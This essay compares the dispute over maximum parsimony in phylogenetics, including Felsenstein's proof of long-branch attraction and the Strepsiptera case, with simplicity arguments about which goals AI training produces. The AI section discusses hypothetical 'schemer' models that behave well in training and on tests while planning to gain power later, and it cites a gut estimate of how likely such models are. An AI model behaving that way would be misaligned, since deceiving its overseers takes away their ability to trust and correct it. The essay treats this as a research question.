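# What the dispute over parsimony in phylogenetics shows about simplicity arguments in AI alignment

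## What was the parsimony dispute, and what has it to do with AI goals?

Phylogenetics is the branch of biology that reconstructs the evolutionary history of living things, usually as a tree. Biologists can't observe the past splits between lineages, so they infer the tree from the features of organisms they can examine. One rule for doing this, called maximum parsimony, is to prefer the tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes to account for the data. From the 1960s onwards, biologists argued, at times bitterly, over whether to believe the tree this rule selects.

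AI safety research has a similar problem. Training determines much of what an AI model does, and may leave it with something like a goal. But no programmer writes the goal in, and several goals may fit everything the model did in training. Some arguments about which goal to expect appeal to simplicity. Biologists have argued this way for decades longer, and they have a mathematical proof of one way such arguments can go wrong.

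### Counting changes on a tree

In an evolutionary tree, branches represent lineages, nodes represent common ancestors whose descendants diverged, and tips represent the species under study. Biologists usually want to know the order of branching first, because it shows which species are most closely related. *Phylogenetic Inference* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the example of lungfish, which are more closely related to frogs than to pufferfish because they share a more recent common ancestor with frogs.

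The evidence comes from characters, which are features that biologists compare across species, such as the presence of hair or the chemical letter at one position in the DNA. Each character takes one of several states. Humans and elephants both have mammary glands because both inherited them from a common ancestor. Birds and bats both fly, but their last common ancestor did not, so flight arose separately in each line. Biologists use the term *homoplasy* for matches that arise through separate changes, as flight did, or through a reversal to an earlier state, rather than through inheritance. The inference is hard because biologists can't tell from a match alone whether it was inherited.

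Four species, A, B, C and D, are enough to show how the counting works. The position of the root makes no difference to a simple count of changes, and if we ignore it, only three trees are possible. The tree (AB)(CD) has a middle branch with A and B at one end and C and D at the other. The alternatives are (AC)(BD) and (AD)(BC). Suppose that A and B have state 1 of some character, while C and D have state 0. On (AB)(CD), if the node where A and B meet has state 1 and the node where C and D meet has state 0, a single change on the middle branch accounts for all four species.

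The tree (AC)(BD) needs at least two changes. If both inner nodes have state 0, then A and B must each have changed to 1 independently. If both have state 1, then C and D must each have changed to 0 independently. If the two nodes have different states, the tree needs three changes, one between the nodes and one at each end. The same reasoning gives a minimum of two for (AD)(BC). The character therefore favours (AB)(CD) by one step, and anyone who prefers another tree has to accept a case of homoplasy.

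Other characters may favour other trees, and some favour none:

| States in A, B, C, D | Changes on (AB)(CD) | Changes on (AC)(BD) | Changes on (AD)(BC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An invented data set has six characters with the pattern in the top row, two with the pattern in the middle row and four with the pattern in the bottom row. The tree (AB)(CD) needs 14 changes, (AC)(BD) needs 18 and (AD)(BC) needs 20, so parsimony ranks (AB)(CD) first. Even that tree needs two more changes than the minimum of one per character, so it still contains homoplasy, though less than the other two.

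The arithmetic is this easy for any single tree, but the number of possible trees grows quickly as species are added. If trees that differ only in the position of the root are counted separately, four species have 15 possible trees and ten have over 34 million, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For large groups, computer programs search among the trees without trying them all.

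### Likelihood, priors and consistency

The main rival to counting changes as a way to rank trees is *maximum likelihood*, which prefers the tree that makes the observed data most probable. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, which differs from the probability that the hypothesis is true. Elliott Sober, a philosopher who has followed the dispute for decades, uses a family example to illustrate both the idea and its chief difficulty in *The Contest Between Parsimony and Likelihood* (Sober, 2004). A child carries two different versions of a gene, A and a, and we want to infer which versions the mother carries. If she is Aa, the probability of such a child is one half, whatever the father carries. If she is AA, the probability is 0 if the father is AA, one half if he is Aa, and 1 if he is aa.

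The hypothesis that the mother is AA has no definite likelihood until we decide how to treat the father's unknown genotype. Statisticians call an unknown that affects the likelihood but isn't what we want to infer a *nuisance parameter*. One standard treatment gives it whatever value makes the data most probable, which here means assuming an aa father. Another averages over the possible genotypes, weighting each by its probability. In phylogenetics, the nuisance parameters include the rates at which characters change along each branch. A tree gives probabilities to data only when combined with a model of how characters change. The simplest such model for DNA, which Jukes and Cantor published in 1969, treats every change from one letter to another as equally probable.

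A *prior* is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines it with the likelihood:

P(tree | data) = P(data | tree) × P(tree) / P(data)

The term P(tree) is the prior, and the left-hand side is the probability of the tree given the data. Simplicity can enter a calculation through the prior. A *simplicity prior* gives simpler hypotheses more probability from the start, so a complicated hypothesis must fit the data better to end up as probable as a simpler one.

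*Statistical consistency* is a property of methods, not hypotheses. A method is consistent, under a stated model of how the data arise, if its estimate is certain to approach the truth as the data grow without limit. For example, the share of heads in a run of tosses is a consistent estimate of a coin's bias, provided that the tosses are independent and the coin stays the same. In 1978 Joseph Felsenstein, a geneticist, proved that parsimony is not always consistent. Under some conditions, it becomes more likely to select a wrong tree as characters accumulate.

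### How the camps formed

The people who developed the first minimum-change, or parsimony, methods did not want to found a school of thought on them. In the early 1960s Anthony Edwards and Luca Cavalli-Sforza, two students of the statistician R. A. Fisher, were building trees of human populations from gene frequencies. They devised a parsimony method and a distance method, then turned to maximum likelihood, hoping to choose between them. Joseph Camin and Robert Sokal published a parsimony algorithm in 1965, partly to show how inaccurate it would be, according to *The Troubled Growth of Statistical Phylogenetics* (Felsenstein, 2001).

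The committed defenders of parsimony were followers of the German entomologist Willi Hennig, whose *Phylogenetic Systematics* appeared in English in 1966. Hennig wanted every named group to consist of an ancestor and all of its descendants. Biologists call such a group a clade, so opponents called Hennig's followers cladists, and the followers soon took pride in the name. Hennig also advised biologists to presume that species sharing a feature inherited it from a common ancestor, unless there was evidence to the contrary. This advice is enough when all the features support the same groupings. When they conflict, biologists have to decide which shared features to reject as evidence of common ancestry, and the cladists used parsimony to decide.

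James Farris gave the fullest defence of parsimony. A biologist who groups A with C must explain every character that groups A with B as a homoplasy, often for no reason except that the chosen tree requires it. Farris (1983), in *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*, calls such explanations ad hoc. He holds that good science keeps them to a minimum, and the most parsimonious tree is by definition the one that needs the fewest. Farris and others drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, counting each conflicting character as evidence against a tree and keeping the tree with the fewest conflicts.

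The opposing camp treated the tree as an unknown quantity, to be estimated by the same standards as any other. In 1981 Felsenstein, its most prominent member, published the first algorithm that made likelihood calculations on trees practical. By then the two sides were barely speaking. Felsenstein recalls that at a 1979 meeting at Harvard they sat on opposite sides of the auditorium and groaned at each other's points. About six months later the cladists founded the Willi Hennig Society. Felsenstein took part in the dispute, so his memoir's account of motives calls for some caution, but the split itself is not in doubt. As late as 2016 the society's journal, *Cladistics*, declared parsimony its "epistemological paradigm".

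The dispute was bad-tempered, but it involved a real disagreement about assumptions. According to Sober, the main complaint against likelihood is that it needs a model of evolution that nobody has much reason to think true. The main complaint against parsimony is that it also rests on an assumption about evolution, but a hidden one. Farris denied that parsimony assumes anything of the kind his critics alleged.

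### Goals that nobody wrote down

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights by *gradient descent*. A training program runs the model on some examples, scores the results, and calculates which direction to change each weight to improve the score. It then nudges all the weights in those directions and repeats the process. The score may measure how well the model predicts text, or it may be a reward for what the model does. Suppose a machine earns reward by picking up litter. On the account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training strengthens whatever circuit in the network made the machine more likely to reach for the litter.

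This procedure does not specify a goal inside the model. A *learned goal* is whatever the trained model's behaviour aims at, and it may differ from what the developers intended. The word "goal" has weaker and stronger senses. *The behavioral selection model* refers to motivations only to predict what a model will do, and does not claim that the network contains anything structured like a motivation. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on deceptive behaviour in AI, makes the stronger assumption that a model makes and carries out plans based on a picture of the world. He grants that this assumption is not innocuous.

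Suppose that developers reward such a model for collecting gold coins. It may come to pursue gold coins, as intended. It may instead pursue gold objects of every kind, which would be a *proxy goal*, a goal that agrees with the intended one in most or all training cases but differs from it elsewhere. It may pursue the reward itself, and collect coins because they bring reward. Or it may be what Carlsmith calls a *schemer*, a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer's final goal could be almost anything that power would help it achieve.

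To be a schemer, a model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must also care about consequences beyond the period over which training scores it, and believe that scoring well now will help bring about the outcomes it wants. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that a model trained with the standard methods of 2023 would be a schemer, if it was goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than human level. He adds that the number is a gut estimate.

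All four models might collect the same coins on the training examples. Good behaviour on further tests would not show which model we have either, because a schemer has every reason to pass them. So forecasters look for another way to rank the candidates, and one option is to compare how simple their goals are. *The behavioral selection model* models this ranking on Bayes' theorem. How well a motivation earns reward serves roughly as the evidence, and "simplicity priors" are among the considerations that decide between motivations that earn equally well.

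### Three claims in one word

Arguments for "the simplest tree" and "the simplest goal" draw on different principles, although they sound like two uses of the same one. Ockham's razor, the maxim against positing more entities than necessary, covers a variety of principles, as Sober (2026) points out in *Ockham's Razor*.

One claim is that the world is simple. Newton held something like this view. According to the same entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he argued in an unpublished manuscript that his principles of parsimony were justified because God created the laws of nature. The biological version would be that evolution reaches its results in few changes, so homoplasy is rare. That is a factual claim, and many biologists would call it false.

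A second claim concerns method. It holds that an investigator should prefer simple hypotheses, whatever the world is like. Andrew Brower, an entomologist and an editor of *Cladistics*, insists in a 2019 lecture that cladistic parsimony is a claim of this kind. In *Systematics and Parsimony*, he says that the preferred tree is the one with the least homoplasy, however much homoplasy there may have been. Farris makes a good comparison with fitting a straight line to scattered points. The person fitting the line makes the leftover scatter as small as possible without having to believe that it is small. Likewise, minimising homoplasy need not presuppose that it is rare. But people trust the fitted line because of a theory of how the scatter arises, and the comparison leaves open what theory would justify trusting the preferred tree.

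The claim about method can be weaker or stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity distinguishes an epistemic principle, that it is rational to *believe* the simpler theory, from a methodological one. Brower's view is close to the methodological principle. He says that cladists prefer the shortest tree, but not because they think it more likely to be true. That position is easy to defend, but it gives little help to a biologist who wants to know how the species evolved.

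The remaining claim is that a process, such as training, tends to produce simple things. Most simplicity arguments about AI goals rest on this claim. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis partly because it is a simple goal, the thought being that training is more likely to produce a simple goal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives a small example. A network is trained to tell apart two classes of objects that differ in both colour and shape, then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by either colour or shape would have worked in training, but the network sorts by colour. Hubinger's explanation is that the colour rule is simpler for gradient descent to implement.

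That explanation is empty if "simpler" just means "the one that training arrives at". In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith warns against the similar mistake of calling a hypothesis simple just because one already thinks it probable. He also distinguishes the simplicity of a hypothesis about training from the simplicity of what training produces. The sentence "Training yields a schemer" is short, but a schemer itself may or may not be a simple piece of machinery.

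The three claims can support one another. If training favours simple machinery, an investigator guessing what is inside a trained model should give simple guesses a higher prior, so the claim about the process justifies a preference in method for that one subject. The simplicity of the world may matter too. Carlsmith suggests that gradient descent may succeed partly because it leans towards simple functions, if the patterns it has to learn are mostly simple. But different evidence would refute each claim. Showing that evolution has been wasteful does not refute Farris, because he never denied it. The usual argument about AI depends on a claim about the process, so showing that gradient descent has no leaning towards simple goals would refute it outright, and its defenders could not rescue it by appealing to simplicity as a rule of method.

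The two cases are comparable because cladists and forecasters of AI goals both infer something unseen from a count. Cladists count changes on a tree. Forecasters count, or more often imagine counting, the bits or parameters needed to specify a goal. Both need the count because the data alone do not decide the matter. Any tree can accommodate any set of characters if one allows enough homoplasy, and many goals fit the same record of good behaviour. Both counts also depend on prior choices, since a biologist may weight some changes more heavily than others, and the length of a program depends on the language it is written in.

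*Reconstructing the Past* (Sober 1988) used the biological dispute as a test case for simplicity in general. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison with AI goals, and it remains an analogy, since no theorem lets us transfer results from one field to the other. It is useful because biologists have got much further. Given a model of evolution, they can calculate when the tree with the fewest changes will be the true one, but no one can yet do the equivalent calculation for an AI's goals.

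## When does more data make parsimony more certain of a wrong tree?

Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, gives a proof that uses only four species and some school algebra. He assumes a true tree with a known chance of change on each branch, then works out what data that tree would produce and which tree parsimony would select from those data. Working biologists never have this information, but assuming it lets him check whether parsimony selects the true tree.

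The true tree is (AB)(CD). It has five branches, one leading to each species and one in the middle. Each character has two states, 0 and 1, and on every branch a change from 0 to 1 is as probable as a change from 1 to 0. The probability that the states at the two ends of a branch differ is P for the branches leading to A and C, and Q for the other three.

When P is much larger than Q, biologists say that A and C sit on long branches. A branch's length is the amount of change expected along it, so a branch can be long because a lot of time passed or because the lineage evolved quickly. The algebra is the same in both cases. The two long branches are not neighbours on the tree, since A's closest relative is B and C's is D. Both B and D have changed little.

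Felsenstein also assumes that characters change independently of one another and that P and Q are the same for every character. He admits that these are strong assumptions.

### Which characters decide the result

Four species with two possible states each give 16 patterns. In two, all the species have the same state, and in eight, a single species differs from the rest. Each of these ten patterns adds the same amount to every tree's score, so they can't affect the ranking.

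The other six patterns split the species two against two. They form three pairs, because swapping the 0s and 1s doesn't change the grouping. The patterns 1100 and 0011 support (AB)(CD), 1010 and 0101 support (AC)(BD), and 1001 and 0110 support (AD)(BC). Each such character needs one fewer change on the tree it supports than on either of the others, so parsimony selects the tree that the most characters support. Whether more data leads parsimony to the true tree therefore depends on which pair that tree produces most often.

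Felsenstein answers it by adding up the possible states of the two inner nodes. Sorting the cases by what happens on the long branches gives the same result and makes the cause easier to see. Each long branch may or may not change, which makes four cases. In each case, a given pair of patterns can arise in only one way on the three short branches. Suppose that both long branches change and no short branch does. Then B, D and the two inner nodes all have the same state, while A and C both have the other one. The result is 1010 or 0101, a character that supports the wrong tree. The probability that all three short branches stay unchanged is (1 − Q)³. The same kind of reasoning fills in the rest of the table:

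| Long branches that change | 1100 or 0011, supporting (AB)(CD) | 1010 or 0101, supporting (AC)(BD) | 1001 or 0110, supporting (AD)(BC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Q(1 − Q)² | Q²(1 − Q) | Q³ |
| A's only | Q(1 − Q)² | Q²(1 − Q) | Q(1 − Q)² |
| C's only | Q(1 − Q)² | Q²(1 − Q) | Q(1 − Q)² |
| Both | Q³ | (1 − Q)³ | Q(1 − Q)² |

Both long branches change with probability P², and the first three rows share the remaining probability of 1 − P². This gives the expected share of characters supporting the true tree and its main rival:

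Share for (AB)(CD) = (1 − P²) × Q(1 − Q)² + P² × Q³

Share for (AC)(BD) = (1 − P²) × Q²(1 − Q) + P² × (1 − Q)³

Subtracting the second from the first and simplifying leaves:

Difference = (1 − 2Q) × [Q(1 − Q) − P²]

Felsenstein takes Q to be below one half. (At one half, the state at one end of a short branch would reveal nothing about the state at the other.) The first factor is then positive, and the sign of the difference depends on the second. The remaining tree, (AD)(BC), never overtakes (AC)(BD), because its share is smaller by (1 − 2Q)(P − Q)², which can't be negative. So parsimony converges on the wrong tree when

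P² > Q(1 − Q)

When Q is small, the right-hand side is close to Q, so parsimony fails when changes on both long branches are more likely than a change on the short middle branch. Only a change on the middle branch can give A and B a shared inherited state that C and D lack. If A and C match by coincidence more often than such changes occur, parsimony wrongly groups A with C. Biologists call this error *long-branch attraction*.

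### Two sets of numbers

Suppose that Q is 0.1. Parsimony then fails whenever P is above 0.3, since 0.3² is 0.09, which is also 0.1 × 0.9. The table gives the results for one value of P on each side of that line:

| | P = 0.4, Q = 0.1 | P = 0.2, Q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P² | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Q(1 − Q) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Characters supporting (AB)(CD), the true tree | 6.82% | 7.78% |
| Characters supporting (AC)(BD) | 12.42% | 3.78% |
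| Characters supporting (AD)(BC) | 5.22% | 2.98% |
| Tree that parsimony settles on | (AC)(BD) | (AB)(CD) |

In the left-hand column, nearly twice as many characters support the wrong grouping, (AC)(BD), as the right one. Almost all of those characters arise when both long branches change and none of the short branches do. Both long branches change in 16 per cent of characters, and the short branches all stay the same in 72.9 per cent of those. That makes 11.66 per cent of all characters, out of the 12.42 per cent that support (AC)(BD). About three quarters of the characters support no tree over another.

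This can happen even when change is rare. If Q is 0.01, parsimony fails once P passes about 0.0995, so a one-in-ten chance of change on the long branches is just enough. Felsenstein had proved in 1973 that parsimony gives the same tree as maximum likelihood when the probabilities of change are small enough. He explains that the two results don't conflict because the earlier proof kept the ratio of P to Q fixed while both shrank. If we start with P at 0.1 and Q at 0.01 and divide both by ten, P² falls to 0.0001 while Q(1 − Q) is still almost 0.001, so parsimony succeeds. Slow evolution therefore keeps parsimony from failing only if the ratio of P to Q does not grow as the rates fall.

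Parsimony is somewhat safer with DNA than with two-state characters, because DNA has four letters, so two independent changes often produce different ones. Genome 570's *Week 4* (2016), a set of slides from Felsenstein's course, gives the condition for failure with DNA as roughly P² > 3Q when P and Q are both small.

### Why a larger sample hardens the error

By the law of large numbers, the share of characters with each pattern approaches that pattern's probability as the number of characters grows. A pattern with a probability of 12 per cent may appear in 7 or 17 per cent of the characters in a small sample, but it will appear in close to 12 per cent of those in a very large one. So the most probable pair of patterns is certain to eventually become and remain the most common pair in the data.

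With P at 0.4 and Q at 0.1, a sample of 100 characters contains on average about 7 that support the true tree and 12 that support (AC)(BD). The true tree can get more support than (AC)(BD) only through random error, which matters less in larger samples. This happens in about 8 out of 100 samples of 100 characters, but in only about one in 50,000 samples of 1,000 characters.

The usual checks of reliability don't reveal the error. In one of them, the *bootstrap*, a program draws characters at random from the data, allowing repeats, to make a new data set of the original size. It then builds a tree from that set and repeats the process many times. Biologists count a grouping as well supported if it appears in nearly all of these trees. But each redrawn set inherits the surplus of misleading characters, so support for the wrong tree climbs towards 100 per cent. The entomologist Johannes Bergsten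 found such misleadingly high support in published work. In *A review of long-branch attraction* (2005), he warns against trusting high support values from studies with thousands of characters and very few species.

The theorem concerns more data *of the same kind*. Bergsten objects that biologists who add data usually add another gene, or anatomical features, with different patterns of change. These new characters may not share the bias of the old ones, so he considers the slogan that more data only reinforces the wrong tree a gross simplification. He concedes that a lineage that evolves fast in one gene may well evolve fast in the next.

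### What Felsenstein concluded

Felsenstein was less critical of parsimony than the later reputation of his result suggests. He thought the condition for failure was fairly intuitive, and didn't expect it to make anyone abandon the method. He also proved that two other methods can fail in the same way. One was Camin and Sokal's version of parsimony, in which characters can't revert to an earlier state. The other was the compatibility method, which looks for the largest set of characters that could all have evolved on one tree without homoplasy. All three methods are consistent when parallel change is rare, and he still considered them candidates for a method that works tolerably well under many models of evolution.

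Readers could take his theorem as a warning about parsimony, or they could regard the conditions for failure as so extreme that the theorem vindicates the method. They "must decide for themselves," he wrote. He did insist that biologists should consider their methods "guilty until proven innocent". His model was too simple, since real characters don't all follow the same probabilities, but he thought that pointing this out did nothing to show that parsimony works on real data.

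Later work found that parsimony can also fail under less extreme conditions. Michael Hendy and David Penny found in 1989 that with five species it can fail even when every lineage evolves at the same rate. A lineage that split off early and has only one species in the study will have a long branch because no other species in the study branches off it. As Bergsten recounts, Junhyong Kim showed in 1996 that parsimony can fail on some lopsided trees whose branches are all equally long. Lam (2021), in *Phylogeny of Five Taxa in the Felsenstein and Farris Zones*, worked out the boundary between success and failure for five species when two unrelated ones evolve fast.

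In 2003, John Huelsenbeck and Kristina Lander studied how often such trees might arise. They generated trees at random from a simple model in which species form and die out, and calculated how often parsimony would be inconsistent on them. According to Bergsten's summary, it rarely was when every living species was included. In the worst case they examined, with eight species sampled from a group a hundred times larger and a high rate of change, parsimony was inconsistent on 13 per cent of trees. The figure depends on the model that generated the trees, but it suggests that biologists can expect to meet this problem occasionally, mostly when they sample few species from a large group.

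### Why likelihood escapes

Maximum likelihood recovers the true tree for the same four species. It finds the branch probabilities that best fit the data for each of the three trees, then compares the trees. It uses all 16 patterns, including the ten that make no difference to parsimony.

Those ten contain information that parsimony does not use. With P at 0.4 and Q at 0.1, A differs from all the others in 18.18 per cent of characters, and so does C, while the figure for B and for D is only 6.18 per cent. Parsimony counts one change for each of these characters on every tree, so they do not affect which tree it chooses. In a likelihood calculation, they are evidence that A and C have changed a great deal. Lineages that have changed so much will often reach the same state by chance, so the many matches between A and C can be explained without a common ancestor.

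A short calculation confirms that the wrong tree can't account for the data, whatever its branch lengths. Let the score for two species be the share of characters on which they match minus the share on which they differ. In this model, the score is the product of one factor for each branch on the path between them. The factor is 1 minus twice the branch's probability of change, so it is 0.2 for a long branch and 0.8 for a short one. A and B therefore score 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, as do C and D. The path from A to D also crosses the middle branch, so they score 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.128, as do B and C.

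Suppose the tree were (AC)(BD). Together, the paths from A to B and from C to D would cross each outer branch once and the middle branch twice. So would the paths from A to D and from B to C. The product of the first two scores would therefore equal the product of the other two. The actual products are 0.0256 and about 0.0164, and no branch lengths on (AC)(BD) can produce that difference. The same argument rules out (AD)(BC). Only the true tree can reproduce the frequencies of all the patterns, so its likelihood comes to exceed the others' as characters accumulate.

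This guarantee holds when the model of change is right or includes the true process as a special case. Likelihood can go wrong under a false model, and Felsenstein called the need for a believable one the weakness of the approach. The guarantee also depends on estimating only a handful of branch probabilities. Farris had shown in 1973 that parsimony is itself a likelihood method if one also estimates the state of every character in every ancestor, but the number of unknowns then grows with the data and the guarantee no longer holds.

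### The twisted-wing insects

Long-branch attraction is hard to identify in nature because the true tree is unknown. The best-known suspected case involves Strepsiptera, a group of parasitic insects. Entomologists traditionally placed them with the beetles, though without much evidence. In the 1990s, parsimony analyses of DNA from ribosomal genes placed them with the true flies instead. On the resulting trees, the flies and the Strepsiptera both had unusually long branches.

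In 1997 Huelsenbeck tested whether long-branch attraction could explain why parsimony groups Strepsiptera with flies. *Are strepsipterans related to flies?* (Maddison 2004) repeats part of his test. It starts from a tree that places Strepsiptera beside the beetles, with branch lengths and a model of DNA change estimated from the real sequences. A program then simulates evolution along that tree to produce 100 artificial data sets, each with 770 DNA positions, as in the real one. Parsimony wrongly grouped Strepsiptera with the flies in 73 of the 100. A biologist who uses parsimony should therefore expect the fly grouping even if it is false. Likelihood, applied to the real sequences, placed Strepsiptera with the beetles.

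The simulation shows that the branches are long enough to attract each other, but it can't show that the two groups are unrelated. Bergsten points out that two lineages with long branches may also be close relatives that perhaps inherited a fast rate of change from a shared ancestor. Critics also objected that the 1990s studies included very few species and ignored important anatomical evidence, and that the result depended on a single character. Bergsten thinks the critics had a good case at the time, but he concludes from the many other examples published since that nobody can still call long-branch attraction purely hypothetical. His conclusion carries some weight because his review appeared in the cladists' own journal.

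Whole genomes have since strengthened the case for grouping Strepsiptera with the beetles. *Genomic and morphological evidence converge to resolve the enigma of strepsiptera* (Niehuis, Hartig and colleagues, 2012) reports "overwhelming support" for Strepsiptera as the beetles' closest living relatives. Its data included only two beetles, so a larger study followed. *Strepsiptera, Phylogenomics and the Long Branch Attraction Problem* (Boussau, Walton and colleagues, 2014) compared 36 species at 92,836 positions in their proteins. Every analysis it reports that used a model of evolution made Strepsiptera the sister group of the beetles. Parsimony's shortest tree, which needed 362,884 changes, instead put Strepsiptera outside a group made up of the beetles and the lacewings with their relatives. Placing Strepsiptera beside the beetles needed 81 more changes. In 1,000 bootstrap rounds, parsimony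 never put them next to the beetles or among them.

Those comparisons count against parsimony only if the models are right about the beetles, and the models were not perfect. The team simulated data from each fitted model and counted the different amino acids at a typical position. The real data had 3.33. The simplest models gave 3.90, so they underestimated how often separate lineages arrive at the same amino acid and were themselves vulnerable to long-branch attraction. Another model gave 2.70, so it overestimated this. The models placed Strepsiptera in the same position despite their opposite errors, which makes it less likely that long-branch attraction produced the result.

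The cause of parsimony's error is less certain. With the larger data set, parsimony no longer grouped Strepsiptera firmly with the flies, but its new placement was also unusual. Boussau and colleagues suspect long-branch attraction but don't settle on a single cause, because differences in chemical composition between species, or in rates between positions, could also cause such an error. They do conclude that adding data doesn't correct for a wrong model.

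### Breaking up long branches

The most widely recommended remedy is to add species rather than characters. Suppose that we find a species E whose lineage left A's branch halfway along. Any change that happened before the split will usually appear in both A and E, and these shared states hold the two together on the tree. Any change that happened after it will appear in A alone, and E's different state exposes the match between A and C as a coincidence. To draw A and E together towards C, parsimony now has to rely mainly on the changes before the split. If the whole branch had a change probability of 0.4, each half has one of about 0.28. (It is not 0.2, because two changes on the same branch cancel out.)

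Bergsten lists many studies in which adding species overturned an earlier result, but this doesn't always work. A new species may have a long branch of its own and create a new problem. Sometimes the relatives that would divide the branch are extinct, so there is no species to add. Strepsiptera may be such a case. McMahon, Hayward and Kathirithamby (2011), in *The First Molecular Phylogeny of Strepsiptera (Insecta) Reveals an Early Burst*, conclude that the group's long branch "may never be easy to 'break up'".

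Another option is to choose representatives that have evolved slowly. Biologists did this with the nematodes, or roundworms, whose place among the animals was long in doubt. Aguinaldo, Turbeville, Linford and colleagues (1997), in *Evidence for a clade of nematodes, arthropods and other moulting animals*, compared a ribosomal gene across many animals. When they included fast-evolving nematodes, the whole group came out at the base of the animals with two-sided bodies. When they kept only the slowest-evolving nematode, it came out next to the arthropods, the group that contains insects and crabs. The *outgroup*, the distant relatives that biologists include to locate the root of a tree, probably caused the first result. An outgroup almost always sits on a long branch, which can pull fast-evolving species towards the root.

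A later study gives more direct evidence that the fast rate caused the original placement. *Genome-scale evidence of the nematode-arthropod clade* reports that as the researchers removed sequences, bringing the data closer to equal rates in nematodes and arthropods, the tree shifted gradually towards grouping the two together. If the original placement had reflected real kinship, there would be little reason to expect support for it to weaken as they removed the fastest sequences.

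Biologists can also test a suspicious grouping directly. Two long branches can attract each other only if both are in the analysis, so Mark Siddall and Michael Whiting, who doubted the case against the fly grouping, proposed removing each branch in turn and rebuilding the tree. If either branch moves when the other is removed, attraction probably put them together. Bergsten recommends this test and advises running every analysis with and without the outgroup. He adds that no single test settles a case. A convincing case combines a method known to be prone to the error, a simulation in which the branches do attract, and independent evidence, such as anatomy, that the two groups are not close relatives.

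## Was inconsistency a fair objection, and what do biologists do now?

The cladists found no error in Felsenstein's algebra but argued for forty years that it had no bearing on their method. Their best reply is that the theorem describes how parsimony behaves under one model of evolution, and nobody knows which model is true. The statistical school accepts this but denies that it makes the theorem irrelevant to parsimony.

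### Farris and the cost of coincidence

Farris defended the shortest tree by arguing that it needs the fewest ad hoc claims of homoplasy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. O. Wiley had made a similar argument in Popper's terms in 1975. In Wiley's version, each character suggests a tree on which it changes as little as possible, and biologists then test that tree against all the other characters. The most parsimonious tree is the one with the fewest refuted claims of common inheritance.

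Neither argument takes into account how fast lineages evolve, and Farris considered this a great merit. He thought the statistical approach was "wrong from the start" because it requires biologists to know in detail how evolution works before they can study its history. His objection was partly justified in 1983, since real DNA typically violates the assumptions of simple models like Jukes and Cantor's.

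The statistical reply is that many claims of homoplasy are not ad hoc. In the worked example of Felsenstein's theorem, the characters on which A differs from all the other species show that its lineage has changed a great deal. A biologist who attributes many of the matches between A and C to chance therefore has independent evidence for doing so. Farris's count gives every coincidence the same weight, whether it falls on a branch where change is frequent or on one where it is rare.

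### Events that happened only once

In *Probabilism and Phylogenetic Inference*, Siddall and Kluge (1997) make the more radical argument that probability, in the sense of frequency, applies only to classes with many members, such as coin tosses. The history of life happened once, and exactly one tree is true, so they think it makes no sense to give trees probabilities of this kind. In one of their examples, 86 per cent of people bitten by a spider survive if they receive antivenom in time. That figure is equally consistent with a patient living or dying, so they conclude that it explains neither outcome.

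This argument would rule out ordinary genetic inference too. The mother in Sober's genetic example also has only one genotype, yet her child's genotype is evidence about it, because the rules of inheritance hold across many families. In phylogenetics, the repeated events are the changes at thousands of DNA positions. Siddall and Kluge also complain that maximum likelihood gives every tree a probability above zero when only one can be true. But a tree's likelihood is the probability of the data if that tree is true, and the data can have some probability under each of several false hypotheses.

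Their own example of a historical inference works the same way. A man is hanging in an empty room locked from the inside, with a puddle under his feet. They infer that he stood on a block of ice and waited for it to melt. As they stress, nobody needs statistics about suicides to reach this conclusion, but it still rests on a likelihood argument without the numbers. The puddle supports the ice hypothesis only because we would expect a puddle if there had been ice and would be surprised to find one otherwise.

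Siddall and Kluge also enlist Popper. They use his measure of how well evidence corroborates a hypothesis, which depends on three probabilities. Let L be the likelihood of the hypothesis, given what we already know. Let k be the probability of the evidence on background knowledge alone, and r the probability of the hypothesis on the same basis. Popper's degree of corroboration, C, then works out as:

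C = (L − k) / [(1 − r)L + k]

For a given set of data, k is the same for every tree. If the trees also start out equally probable, r is the same too, and C rises whenever L does. The best corroborated tree is then the one with the highest likelihood. In 2001, Kevin de Queiroz and Steven Poe argued on similar grounds that Popper's writings favour likelihood over parsimony.

Siddall and Kluge can answer this by insisting that Popper's probabilities are logical ones, which nobody may calculate from rates of change. But they then need some other argument that a tree with fewer homoplasies makes the data more probable. In Felsenstein's example, such a tree does not make the data more probable when the probabilities are ordinary ones.

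### Consistent under which model?

A method is consistent or inconsistent only in relation to a model. Farris complained in 1986 that one can make any method inconsistent by imagining suitable circumstances, and that the charge against parsimony therefore shows nothing. Brower adds that nobody can check whether a method is converging on the right tree for real species, since nobody knows what that tree is. Siddall and Kluge point out that biologists never have infinite data anyway.

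Much of this is correct. Felsenstein himself wrote in 2004 that likelihood has few guarantees when the model is wrong. Sober, who is not a cladist, denied that one special case can justify or refute a method, and he constructed an example in which likelihood is inconsistent. Statisticians also disagree about how much consistency matters. Fisher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, placed inconsistent estimators "outside the pale of decent usage", but his student Edwards treated likelihood as a basic principle that doesn't need to be justified by how it would perform in repeated samples.

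In the worked example, parsimony already fails in most samples of 100 characters, and biologists do use samples of that size. The point that the theorem concerns infinite data is therefore a weaker defense of parsimony than it looks.

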